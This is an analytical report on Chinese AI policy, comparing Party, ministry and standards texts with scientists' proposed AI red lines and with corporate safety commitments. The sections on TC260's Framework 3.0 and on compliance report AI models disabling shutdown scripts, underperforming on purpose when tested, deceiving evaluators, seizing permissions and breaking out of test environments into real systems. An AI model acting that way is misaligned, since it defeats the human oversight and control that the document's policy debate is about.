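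The official English translation of Xi's speech emphasizes security more than the Chinese requires. In it, Xi asks, "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" In another translation, edited by the newsletter Sinocism, he asks how "safety" can be guaranteed (Xi, 2026, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*). Both words translate *anquan*. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* likewise uses "safety baseline" where the official translation has "line of security", and concludes that Xi has put technical AI safety at the top of the policy agenda. A reader with only the official English would be less likely to draw that conclusion.

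Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies was more careful. She pointed out in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford, that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the Party's top theory journal had printed an essay that suggested another meaning, the preservation of human judgement and power in a world full of AI. A society could lose that kind of control even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked. The phrase has stayed the same for five years, but its users do not necessarily agree on what it means.

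Language about human control has since entered diplomacy with the United States. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that, after Xi and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". According to jacquesthibs, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs found little further detail in the Chinese record.

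### From the UN to Bletchley

The warning that AI might escape control entered official speech through diplomats. On 18 July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that countries must prevent AI from "turning into a runaway wild horse". He wanted humanity to keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI's collection of quotations. Zeng Yi warned the same meeting about human extinction.

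Zhang called for ways to detect risks early and respond to them, and for testing throughout a system's life. As an ambassador he spoke for his government, but officials at home do not have to study his speeches as they study Xi's. His words are better evidence of what China was willing to say publicly abroad than of what its ministries had been told to do.

In November 2023 China and 28 other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global AI safety summit, in Britain. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Chinese government sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and a former AI researcher at a leading university. AI Safety in China reported that several non-governmental Chinese institutions also attended.

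"Alignment" is the researchers' own term for making an AI's goals match those of people, so a Chinese vice minister had now signed a text that described the problem much as Yao and Bengio do. But the declaration does not mention extinction. It calls for governments to identify shared risks and work together on them, and Sheehan notes that it placed no new requirements on anyone.

### Where the Third Plenum clause sits

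The Central Committee addressed AI safety in its Third Plenum decision of July 2024. The relevant clause has only twelve characters: 建立人工智能安全监管制度. Sheehan translates it literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Because the clause is so short, analysts have looked closely at the text around it.

The AI clause appears in a list with disasters, food and drug safety, and biological hazards. Most of these dangers can injure or kill many people at once, and the drafters asked for emergency response to disasters and for monitoring and early warning of biological hazards. Sheehan infers from the clause's place in this list that the drafters had harm on a similar scale in mind when they added AI.

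The inference is reasonable, but the AI clause's placement weakens it. The clause immediately follows a call to strengthen the cybersecurity system. Cybersecurity covers data theft and network attacks, so a reader could take the AI clause as an extension of it, meaning that the state should protect AI systems from hackers, which would not require any fear of AI itself. Sheehan calls the cybersecurity provision vague, so it doesn't help settle which reading is right.

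The decision was the first in which the Central Committee demanded an oversight system specific to AI, and the ministries have to act on it. The Committee did not name an agency to build the system or describe what it would inspect. It set a 2029 deadline for all the reforms in the decision, so the ministries still have time.

Four months after the plenum, Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. This limit is more definite than any in Xi's other texts, and it looks much like a red line. But it restricts what states may do with AI, while most of the Beijing red lines restrict what AI itself can do.

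### Xi comes round to "loss of control"

Ding Xuexiang, the Standing Committee member who oversees science policy, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. He warned that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He called for countries to agree on rules through the United Nations. He was the most senior official in this sequence to describe the AI race itself as dangerous, although China was behind in that race and so had other reasons to say this.

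Three months later, after Zheng Nanning lectured the Politburo on AI, Xi told its members that AI brings 前所未遇风险挑战 ("risks and challenges never encountered before"), according to the official summary. He told officials to speed up work on laws, policies, ethical guidelines and standards for the use of AI, and to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The Third Plenum's drafters had wanted these same tools for biological hazards and natural disasters, which fits Sheehan's reading of the AI clause quite well.

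The April 2025 remarks are among the most authoritative texts in the sequence because Xi was addressing the country's top leaders. But most of the summary concerns self-reliance in chips and software and the use of AI in industry. Xi did not say what the unfamiliar risks were. He ended the passage on risk with the formula that AI must be "safe [or secure], reliable and controllable", which he had used in 2018, before ChatGPT was released.

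Much of the Shanghai speech's passage on risk therefore repeats instructions that Xi had given 15 months earlier. The 2025 summary already includes the monitoring, warning and emergency systems, as well as the laws, policies, standards and ethical principles that he told his Shanghai audience China was "continuously improving". In 2026 he was recommending to the world some of the measures he had told his own officials to take in 2025.

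Near the end of the Shanghai speech, Xi asked for constant work on "measures to forestall loss of control" (失控). Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Xi had raised the idea at a Politburo study session that January, but about future technologies in general. The Shanghai speech is public in full, unlike the January remarks.

Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks presumably arise within the technology, and secondary risks from its effects elsewhere. Arcesati suggests the distinction may indicate concern about flaws in model design, but she does not think the speech or other signals clearly show that China's leaders share the international safety community's concern with alignment.

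Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, wrote that safety usually came last in earlier leaders' speeches or received a dutiful mention in a list. In Shanghai it was the second of Xi's four main points, and he had also spoken about AI safety at some length at a national science conference a few days before. Lu saw "a subtle but meaningful posture shift" but left open whether it would lead to anything. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another consultancy, was more confident and expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

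The sentence on loss of control is easy to overrate. It is a single clause, and Xi did not say what would lose control or what would happen next. The official summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), repeats the passage on human control almost word for word but omits "loss of control". Xinhua's commentary of the same day also omits it. The full text was public, so nobody was hiding the sentence, but the officials who chose what to highlight did not consider it one of the most important points.

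### A close reading of the *Qiushi* article

The Party press had not agreed in 2026 that AI was something to fear. In June, *Qiushi*'s website (求是网) carried an essay by Yang Jianlei (杨建磊) from *Hongqi Wengao*, another Party magazine. Yang described panic about machines replacing humans as a "fog" (迷雾) of misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgement. He argued that AI is a tool with no consciousness or values of its own, and that people must stop imagining it as humanlike. In their introduction, the editors were more cautious and mentioned the risk that AI's values might go wrong.

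In mid-September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Anthropic researchers' warnings about losing control of AI and human extinction had drawn attention in China, and that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks.

Qing Yuan's article appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November, three days before Xi met Trump. The byline gives no post or institution. Party publications often use pen names, so the author could be an official, a scholar or a group of editors. *Qiushi* is the Central Committee's journal, so the article has far more standing than a newspaper column, but like any commentary, it is not binding.

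The warning comes at the end of a paragraph about risks that cross borders. Qing Yuan first discusses forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems in 2026, and weapons that could escalate a war through an algorithm's mistake. Qing Yuan then calls it "even more alarming" (更令人警惕的是) that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint (已有脱离人类约束的迹象) and that, during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect. Qing Yuan ends the sentence with the possibility of major risks "threatening human survival" (威胁人类生存).

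Qing Yuan describes signs of escape as "already" present, but treats divergent goals and a threat to survival only as possibilities. The scientists who signed in Shanghai in 2025 took a similar position, that current systems can undermine human control and that catastrophe might follow.

Qing Yuan probably uses "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) in the technical sense, in which AI improves itself faster than people can keep up. Earlier in the article, Qing Yuan writes that advanced AI agents show signs of continuous "self-evolution" (自我进化) and that existing tests cannot predict the limits of their abilities. But the Chinese term's meaning is less certain than the English suggests. jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, and Chinese leaders do talk about AI this way in an economic sense. According to Geopolitechs, Premier Li Qiang quoted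 Xi in July 2025 as saying that the technology was on the verge of explosive growth.

Qing Yuan uses the warning to argue that no country can deal with such risks alone. The second part of the article lists problems with international governance, including slow negotiations, overlapping forums and "certain countries" that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. Qing Yuan no longer mentions the threat to human survival when proposing solutions. The article recommends research on tracing software flaws, spotting deepfakes and making AI trustworthy in general, but none specifically on systems that escape control.

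Qing Yuan's call for red lines is half a sentence long. Qing Yuan writes that governments should leave "reasonable room for experiment" (合理试验空间) for industrial innovation, release AI's full value to the real economy and draw "safety red lines that may not be crossed" (不可逾越的安全红线). The room for innovation comes first, and there is no explanation of what to do when an experiment comes close to a line.

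The article's only other mention of red lines hints at what Qing Yuan has in mind. Qing Yuan writes that countries disagree over "ethical red lines" on autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data because their cultures and levels of development differ. None of these topics is among the five Beijing lines. Qing Yuan also tells governments to give up "black-and-white" thinking and let each country choose its own form of regulation. That is hard to reconcile with a red line, since a line that each country draws for itself will not stop an AI that can cross borders.

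Qing Yuan recommends that cooperation start with subjects of "low sensitivity" (低敏感), such as weather warnings, public health, disaster relief and services for ordinary people, where success would build trust for harder subjects later. Qing Yuan says distrust between the great powers has made progress difficult in areas such as joint risk assessment and limits on military AI. This approach may be realistic diplomacy, but it leaves the danger that Qing Yuan finds most alarming until last.

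Sheehan seems right that no outlet of such authority had printed a stronger warning about existential risk. Readers who think the article expresses only the journal's own opinion can point to the rest of the text, which, as jacquesthibs observes, does not ask anyone to slow down. Yang's June essay gives them some support, because it shows that editors in the same part of the Party press had recently published nearly the opposite view. But Yang wrote before Xi spoke publicly of loss of control, and Qing Yuan wrote afterwards.

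*Qiushi*'s website reprinted the warning (求是网) on 27 November and put the red lines and the proposals on a separate page (求是网). Both pages link to the original, but a casual reader would find the first alarming and learn about weather forecasting from the second.

### Dates side by side

The table sets the official texts beside what Chinese scientists were saying at the time.

| Date | Scientists | Party and government |
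|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Gao Wen and co-authors write about an "intelligence explosion" | Ethical Norms: "always under human control" |
| March–May 2023 | Zeng Yi signs the pause letter and the extinction statement | – |
| July 2023 | Zeng warns the Security Council of extinction | Zhang Jun asks for a "stop button" |
| October–November 2023 | Ditchley statement, with unspecified red lines | Global AI Governance Initiative; Bletchley Declaration |
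| March 2024 | Five Beijing red lines | – |
| July 2024 | Yao and Zhou Bowen call for more safety research | Third Plenum clause |
| September 2024 | Venice statement, with early-warning thresholds | – |
| January–April 2025 | Zheng Nanning lectures the Politburo | Ding at Davos; Xi on risks "never encountered before" |
| July–October 2025 | Shanghai statement; Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin back a prohibition | Li Qiang proposes a world AI organisation |
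| January 2026 | Zeng Yi discusses superintelligence in *People's Daily* | Xi mentions loss of control of future technologies |
| April–July 2026 | London Declaration | Xi mentions loss of control of AI |
| November 2026 | – | *Qiushi* warns of a threat to human survival |

Officials raised some of these ideas before the scientists did, and others after. The phrase "always under human control" appeared in a ministry document 18 months before the first of the international statements. Zhang Jun asked for early warning of AI risks 14 months before the scientists in Venice proposed their thresholds, and he called for a stop button three months before the Ditchley signatories demanded that governments be able to shut systems down.

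The scientists wrote about the threat to survival five years before *Qiushi* printed a similar idea. In their 2021 paper, Gao and his co-authors described an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities, and wrote that without countermeasures "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The claim that current systems already show signs of escaping control appeared in *Qiushi* 16 months after it appeared in the Shanghai statement.

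The term "red line" has a more complicated history. Premier Li Qiang told the Davos forum in January 2024, between the Ditchley and Beijing statements, that AI development needed a red line, but he did not say where to draw it. In November 2026, Qing Yuan was still asking governments to set red lines.

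## The five red lines compared with Chinese rules

China has no binding rule that prohibits building or releasing an AI system for crossing one of the five Beijing red lines. Regulators have described all five dangers in some form, and in September 2026 they warned that models may already deceive their testers, but they did so in a voluntary framework. Binding rules mainly cover what chatbots tell the public.

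### What companies must do

The CAC's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. A laboratory that trains a model and keeps it in-house is exempt. This is a large gap, because a model that can copy itself or hide its skills gains that ability during training, whether or not it is ever released.

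Providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which include almost every public chatbot, must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. Companies prepare by following TC260's standard, which lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine. When testers sample the model's answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

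None of the 31 risks covers a model copying itself, seeking power or misleading its testers. A model that could install itself on another server would therefore pass if it gave acceptable answers on subjects such as the Party.

Yet the first version of this standard, from the end of February 2024, did mention such dangers. TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also warned them about models that help to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these risks. TC260 published this version less than two weeks before the scientists met in Beijing, so their list cannot have been the source of the warnings. The Ditchley statement might have been, but the drafters could also have taken the ideas from foreign research.

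The generative AI rules set no fines of their own. They refer regulators to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, the CAC can issue a warning, order corrections or suspend the service.

The most important of those laws, the Cybersecurity Law, was amended with effect from 1 January 2026 to include an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives developers no new duty. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for neglecting network security to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which applies to failures with especially serious consequences, such as disabling critical infrastructure. An operator could face that fine over an incident that involved AI, but only after the damage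 had occurred.

China's rules on research ethics come closest to requiring a check on a model before it is built. Since December 2023, organisations that do ethically sensitive research, including in AI, have had to set up an ethics committee of at least seven people. Outside experts must carry out a second review of some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for uses that put safety or health at risk. A general-purpose language model does not obviously belong in that category, and the list of projects does not include self-copying or deception.

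A comprehensive AI law could fill these gaps. According to The Straits Times, Sun Xiaobo of the foreign ministry told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation, so enactment is probably not close. Of the two drafts by scholars, the one from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require a permit for any AI on a "negative list". The government could put the five red lines on such a list, but it has not adopted the idea.

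### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260 has published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* every September since 2024. The introduction to Version 1.0 (2024) presents the document as a way to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Version 1.0 warns that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control. It also warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

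That was six months after the Beijing meeting, and there is considerable overlap with the scientists' list, but the scientists' list does not include self-awareness. Gao Wen and Zhang Bo, who never signed an IDAIS statement, had both raised the issue of machine consciousness, so the drafters probably drew on a wider Chinese debate, either alongside the Beijing statement or instead of it.

In version 2.0 the drafters added that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before it started to seek power. They also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, identifies the main changes as a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. The Carnegie Endowment attributes some of the changes to the spread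 of open-source models and the arrival of reasoning models. It also found that the revision kept the Party's "unwavering focus" on the risks of information content.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, goes furthest towards the scientists' position. Earlier versions described loss of control as a future risk, but this one describes part of it as a present defect of models. According to the framework, a model trying to finish a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. This covers most of the Beijing line on deception and part of the line on power-seeking.

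The drafters give three examples in a box, citing industry reports. Some models kept working after an order to stop, by altering or disabling the script that would have shut them down. Others deliberately performed worse when they detected that they were being tested. In the third example, models trying to raise their scores broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems. This sounds very much like the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier.

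Those examples offer a simpler explanation for the new wording than persuasion by Chinese scientists. Developers and testers had published alarming results, and the drafters read them. The signatories may have helped officials see why the results mattered, but TC260 did not need the Venice or Shanghai statements to know that an AI agent had hacked a company in July.

On cyberattack, the TC260 drafters describe an agent that has a legitimate task but decides on its own to launch an attack and carries it out without human help. They write that in severe cases this could cause large-scale incidents without warning. The Beijing red line also requires serious damage, so the two texts are close, though neither specifies how much damage counts as serious.

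The preface also warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself recursively, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their control. In line with the signatories' concerns, TC260 commits to "actively" studying common guidelines for catastrophic AI risks (灾难性风险). However, the same paragraph makes promoting AI innovation the first priority (第一要务), and a later list of safety risks includes foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips.

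### Who wrote the framework

The CAC supervises the framework, and Geopolitechs regards the annual updates as the CAC's way of keeping influence over AI policy through a technically strong committee. The national internet emergency centre, which handles cyber incidents, organised the drafting of version 2.0. For version 3.0, Xinhuanet's (新华网) *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released") names two participants, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre. It describes the others only as professional institutions, research institutes and companies.

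The announcement names none of the signatories or their employers. The term "research institutes" could easily include BAAI or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and it would be odd if the CAC had consulted neither, but their participation is a guess.

There is firmer evidence that a colleague of the signatories helped explain the framework. The CAC's website carried a commentary on version 2.0 by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had helped host the IDAIS meeting that July. According to China Daily, Wang called the shift from preventing risks to keeping AI under human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance, and wrote that the framework protects the long-term survival of humanity. The CAC evidently trusted someone from the laboratory to interpret its text. This gave Wang some influence, since companies and local officials read such commentaries to find out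 what a vague principle means, but he was explaining wording that TC260 had already published.

### Guidance on agents

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running programs or sending messages. The Straits Times reports that developers have to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning and software flaws, and leave the final decision over an agent's actions to the user.

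This is closer to the scientists' concerns than a test of political answers, but "improve" is a weak instruction, because a developer could follow it by cutting its detection time from an hour to 50 minutes. The Beijing signatories wanted developers to demonstrate that their systems would not cross any red line.

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA, 2026) published a more practical guide to agents like OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model run commands on a computer, read its files and control its browser. CAICT and Tencent's cloud company were among the main authors. They advise users to limit an agent's permissions, keep its actions traceable and check it from installation to removal. Limiting permissions would give an agent less opportunity to copy itself or take resources, though the guide was written mainly to address everyday security problems.

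### Line by line

| Red line | Chinese text that names the danger | Is it binding? | Who tests for it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself | Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0 (copying); 3.0 (recursive self-improvement) | No | Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, by choice | None specified |
| Seeking power | Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0; 3.0 (taking permissions and resources) | No | CAICT has a test category, but published no results for early 2025 | None specified |
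| Helping to make weapons of mass destruction | Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0 | No, though criminal law binds whoever makes the weapon | Shanghai AI Laboratory, by choice; DeepSeek, under its own policy | Criminal penalties for the weapon maker |
| Autonomous cyberattack | Framework 3.0 | No, though the Cybersecurity Law bans attacks by people and organisations | Shanghai AI Laboratory, by choice; DeepSeek, under its own policy | Fines or prosecution after an attack |
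| Deceiving designers or regulators | Framework 3.0 | No | Shanghai AI Laboratory, by choice | None specified |

The framework only recommends measures, so it bans nothing, even where its wording exactly matches a red line. The Cybersecurity Law also forbids supplying programs made specifically for breaking into networks, but a general-purpose model is not made specifically for that, even if it is good at it.

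The framework may still have some force. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that version 3.0 is "not mandatory" but is a benchmark regulators may use when supervising companies, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260's chatbot standard gained practical force this way. But the CAC would have to start asking for evidence about self-copying or deception, and Wen did not suggest that it had.

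Officials describe three layers of testing: a company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and the regulator carries out spot checks. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies outlined this system to CCTV News (央视新闻) in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On"). In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's technology centre, conceded that China urgently needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. If China lacks regular tests of guardrails, it is unlikely to have regular tests for scheming.

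Nicolas Miailhe, who founded The Future Society, welcomed version 3.0 in an October interview with The Paper (澎湃新闻), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) ("Miailhe: If AI Has a 20% Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?"). But he said that drawing red lines is not enough, and that countries need ways to verify and enforce the lines before AI gets near them. He credited China with the ability to govern through mandatory rules. China has so far done this for chatbots but not for the five red lines.

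### A model that can copy itself

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a model that can install its own weights on other machines, and the company plans to publish those weights. This is plausible, because one of the systems that copied themselves in the Fudan tests ran on a model whose weights Alibaba had already released.

The generative AI rules do not apply during training. The company may need an ethics review, depending on whether its committee regards the model as a sensitive project. Nobody has to test whether the model can copy itself, and an engineer who discovers this ability has no specific duty to tell a regulator.

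Next the company decides how to release the model. If it also runs a chatbot for the Chinese public, it must complete the security assessment and file its algorithm. The company will test the chatbot's answers about politics, discrimination and the other listed risks, and the CAC may test the chatbot too. The assessment covers only the service, so a good result is weak evidence of what the weights can do on somebody else's computer.

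Even that requirement may not apply if the company only uploads the weights. The rules cover those who provide a service to the public, and publishing a file is not clearly a service. A second company that builds a chatbot from the file would have to register the chatbot, but by then anyone abroad could have a copy of the weights.

The company should also consult Framework 3.0, in which TC260 points out that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that a developer cannot repair every copy. Releasing a model that spreads by itself poses the same problem. In a longer version of Wen's interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("News 1+1: AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!"), the interviewer says that version 3.0 draws "red lines" by prohibiting certain conduct in downloading and using open-source models. Those red lines apply to users, and because the framework is voluntary,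 ignoring it carries no penalty of its own.

Under the May guidelines, the company should improve its ability to block and recover from misbehaviour if it packages the model as an agent. It can do this on its own servers, but it cannot block a copy running on someone else's machine.

So the company can publish the model. Chinese rules do not define how reliable self-copying must be before it counts as dangerous, who should measure it, or which agency could forbid the release. They also have no procedure for recalling a model, though a recall would hardly work with open weights. If a copy later breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital has to report the incident and the police can look for a culprit, but they might struggle to find one if no person ordered the attack.

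### Promises by companies and laboratories

Voluntary commitments cover some of these issues. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, two months after its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines. The signatories promised to define the level at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company sets its own limit and judges whether its models stay within it. The signatories also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, but Zhipu missed that deadline.

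Companies committed to less in the domestic pledge they signed through the AIIA in December 2024. Its six commitments cover risk management and safety teams, model testing, data security, secure infrastructure, transparency and research on frontier safety. The signatories did not agree on any test result that would stop a release. In the same period, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that frontier risks had begun to appear in plans for technical standards. This may matter more than the pledge, since Chinese companies are used to following standards.

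The framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 is the most serious Chinese attempt to turn red lines into thresholds. Its risk assessments combine three factors: where a model operates, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. Developers can release a model in the green zone, below the yellow line, and keep monitoring it. They should add safeguards and restrict its use if it crosses the yellow line, and suspend development, deployment or both if it crosses the red line.

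In the first round of tests, none of the 18 models crossed a red line. Most stayed in the green zone for self-copying and deception, but some reasoning models reached the yellow zone. The laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated these tests.

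Zhou Bowen, a co-author, has not signed any IDAIS statement, but his staff have done more than most signatories to make the red lines testable. Developers could still ignore the laboratory's findings.

DeepSeek has since gone further than any promise in the AIIA pledge. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk". Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek Publishes AI Risk Policy; Open-Sourcing Its Strongest Models Will Face Stricter Review") that the policy covers cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek will test every model whose weights it plans to release in all four areas without the safeguards that protect its own service, because the released weights do not include them.

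In each area, DeepSeek assigns a new model a level by comparing it with existing ones. A model weaker than the best open-weight model is L1, and DeepSeek may release it after the usual assessment. A model that equals or beats the best open-weight model, but is weaker than the frontier models that companies offer only through their own services, is L2 and needs a further analysis of risk red lines, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee. A model that equals or beats those frontier models is L3, and DeepSeek may release its weights only if it records a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

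This policy would be stricter on the company in Hangzhou than Chinese law is, since self-copying is plainly relevant to loss of control. But the tiers depend on what other models can already do. Once a competitor releases an open model that copies itself well, a slightly less capable one from DeepSeek could count as L1 and avoid the committee. The Beijing red lines don't change with what competitors release. Cheng Qian (程茜, 2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* ("DeepSeek Has Just Rewritten the Rules! Not Every Model Can Be Open-Sourced"), calls the tiers "three safety red lines", although DeepSeek can release a model in any of them.

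The policy also has several possible origins. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, the minimum under China's research ethics rules, so a binding Chinese rule seems to have shaped how DeepSeek makes the decision. The four risk areas nearly match the four systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. DeepSeek also separates the ability to deceive from the tendency to do so, a distinction the Beijing signatories did not make. A company with customers in Europe would have had good reason to write such a policy even if no Chinese scientist had endorsed the red lines.

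### Whether developers comply

Developers follow the binding rules. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered with the CAC, and a company that wants Chinese customers cannot easily avoid registering. This is good evidence that Chinese regulators could enforce a red line, at least for services inside China, by making it a condition of registration.

There is much less evidence about the voluntary promises. Concordia AI reports that CAICT, which is central to the AIIA commitments, has published full security test results for coding models, but such results do not show whether a company would hold back a dangerous model. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess its model V4-Pro, and Cheng reports that the assessment came out on 25 November, eight days before the policy. An outside assessment is better than a self-assessment, though DeepSeek chose the assessor. Liu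 Xiaojie doubts whether companies will keep rules they wrote themselves once safety conflicts with commercial interests.

Zhipu has shown some caution since it missed the Seoul deadline. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Zhipu's model GLM-5.3. A company may also stage a release for commercial reasons, but a staged release at least gives it time to find problems before it makes the weights public.

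Meanwhile, models are getting closer to the red lines. Concordia AI relaunched its monitoring platform for frontier risks in July 2026, and within a month it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI is not a regulator, so nobody was required to act on the crossings. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese rules had not required Moonshot to check for that behaviour beforehand.

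## Where the state declines to follow, and what explains the agreement that exists

The Chinese state has not adopted the ban on superintelligence that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin endorsed in October 2025. When American executives proposed the much milder step of slowing AI development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry responded coldly.

### The answer to a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Two days later, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, for comment. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports him as saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served no one's interest.

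Guo's Chinese wording is less clearly about AI. He objected to "spreading threat narratives of every kind" (散播各种威胁叙事). The reporter had asked him about both the slowdown and Amodei's view that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security, but the English report omits the second part of the question. Guo could have meant narratives about the threat from AI, the threat from China, or both. Xinhua's editors chose the first meaning by adding "AI" to his phrase in the headline of their Chinese report, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026) ("Foreign Ministry: Spreading AI Threat Narratives Serves No One's Interest").

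The headline of Rao (2026), *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, goes a little further than Guo's words, because he never said whether China would slow down. But he had an easy chance to welcome a slowdown and instead called for open and inclusive AI development.

His answer is weaker evidence about slowdowns in general than it appears. Amodei's essay also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so agreeing with it would have meant accepting a plan to keep China behind. Two days before Amodei published, Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reported a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. A proposal from a neutral country that did not include export controls would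 be a better test.

On the day Guo spoke, the standards committee TC260 released version 3.0 of its safety framework, which gives examples of models that deceive their testers and evade shutdown. Guo's remarks and the framework are compatible if officials believe both that the danger is real and that American companies exploit it.

### Six risks from the security minister

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI on 13 September in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the magazine of the internet regulator, the CAC. It appeared a day after Amodei's, so it is unlikely to be a reply. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) ("State Security Minister Chen Yixin Writes on AI Governance") highlights how he links AI governance to the national security goals of the current five-year plan.

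Chen lists six risks, which the financial site JRJ describes at length in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("China's State Security Minister: AI Development Brings Six Major Risks and Challenges").

| Risk | What Chen fears | Who or what does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, rumours and armies of automated accounts | "Hostile forces" and others with bad intentions |
| Cyberattack | Rapid discovery of software flaws, cheap and automatic attacks | Some countries and organisations |
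| Espionage and leaks | Mass collection of secrets and personal data | Foreign spies, and Chinese users of foreign AI products |
| Technological imbalance | Export controls, monopolised standards, closed ecosystems | Countries with an early lead in AI |
| Social governance | Biased or opaque algorithms, decisions for which nobody is responsible | Faulty systems and laws that lag behind them |
| Warfare | AI that finds targets and helps commanders decide | Armies that use it |

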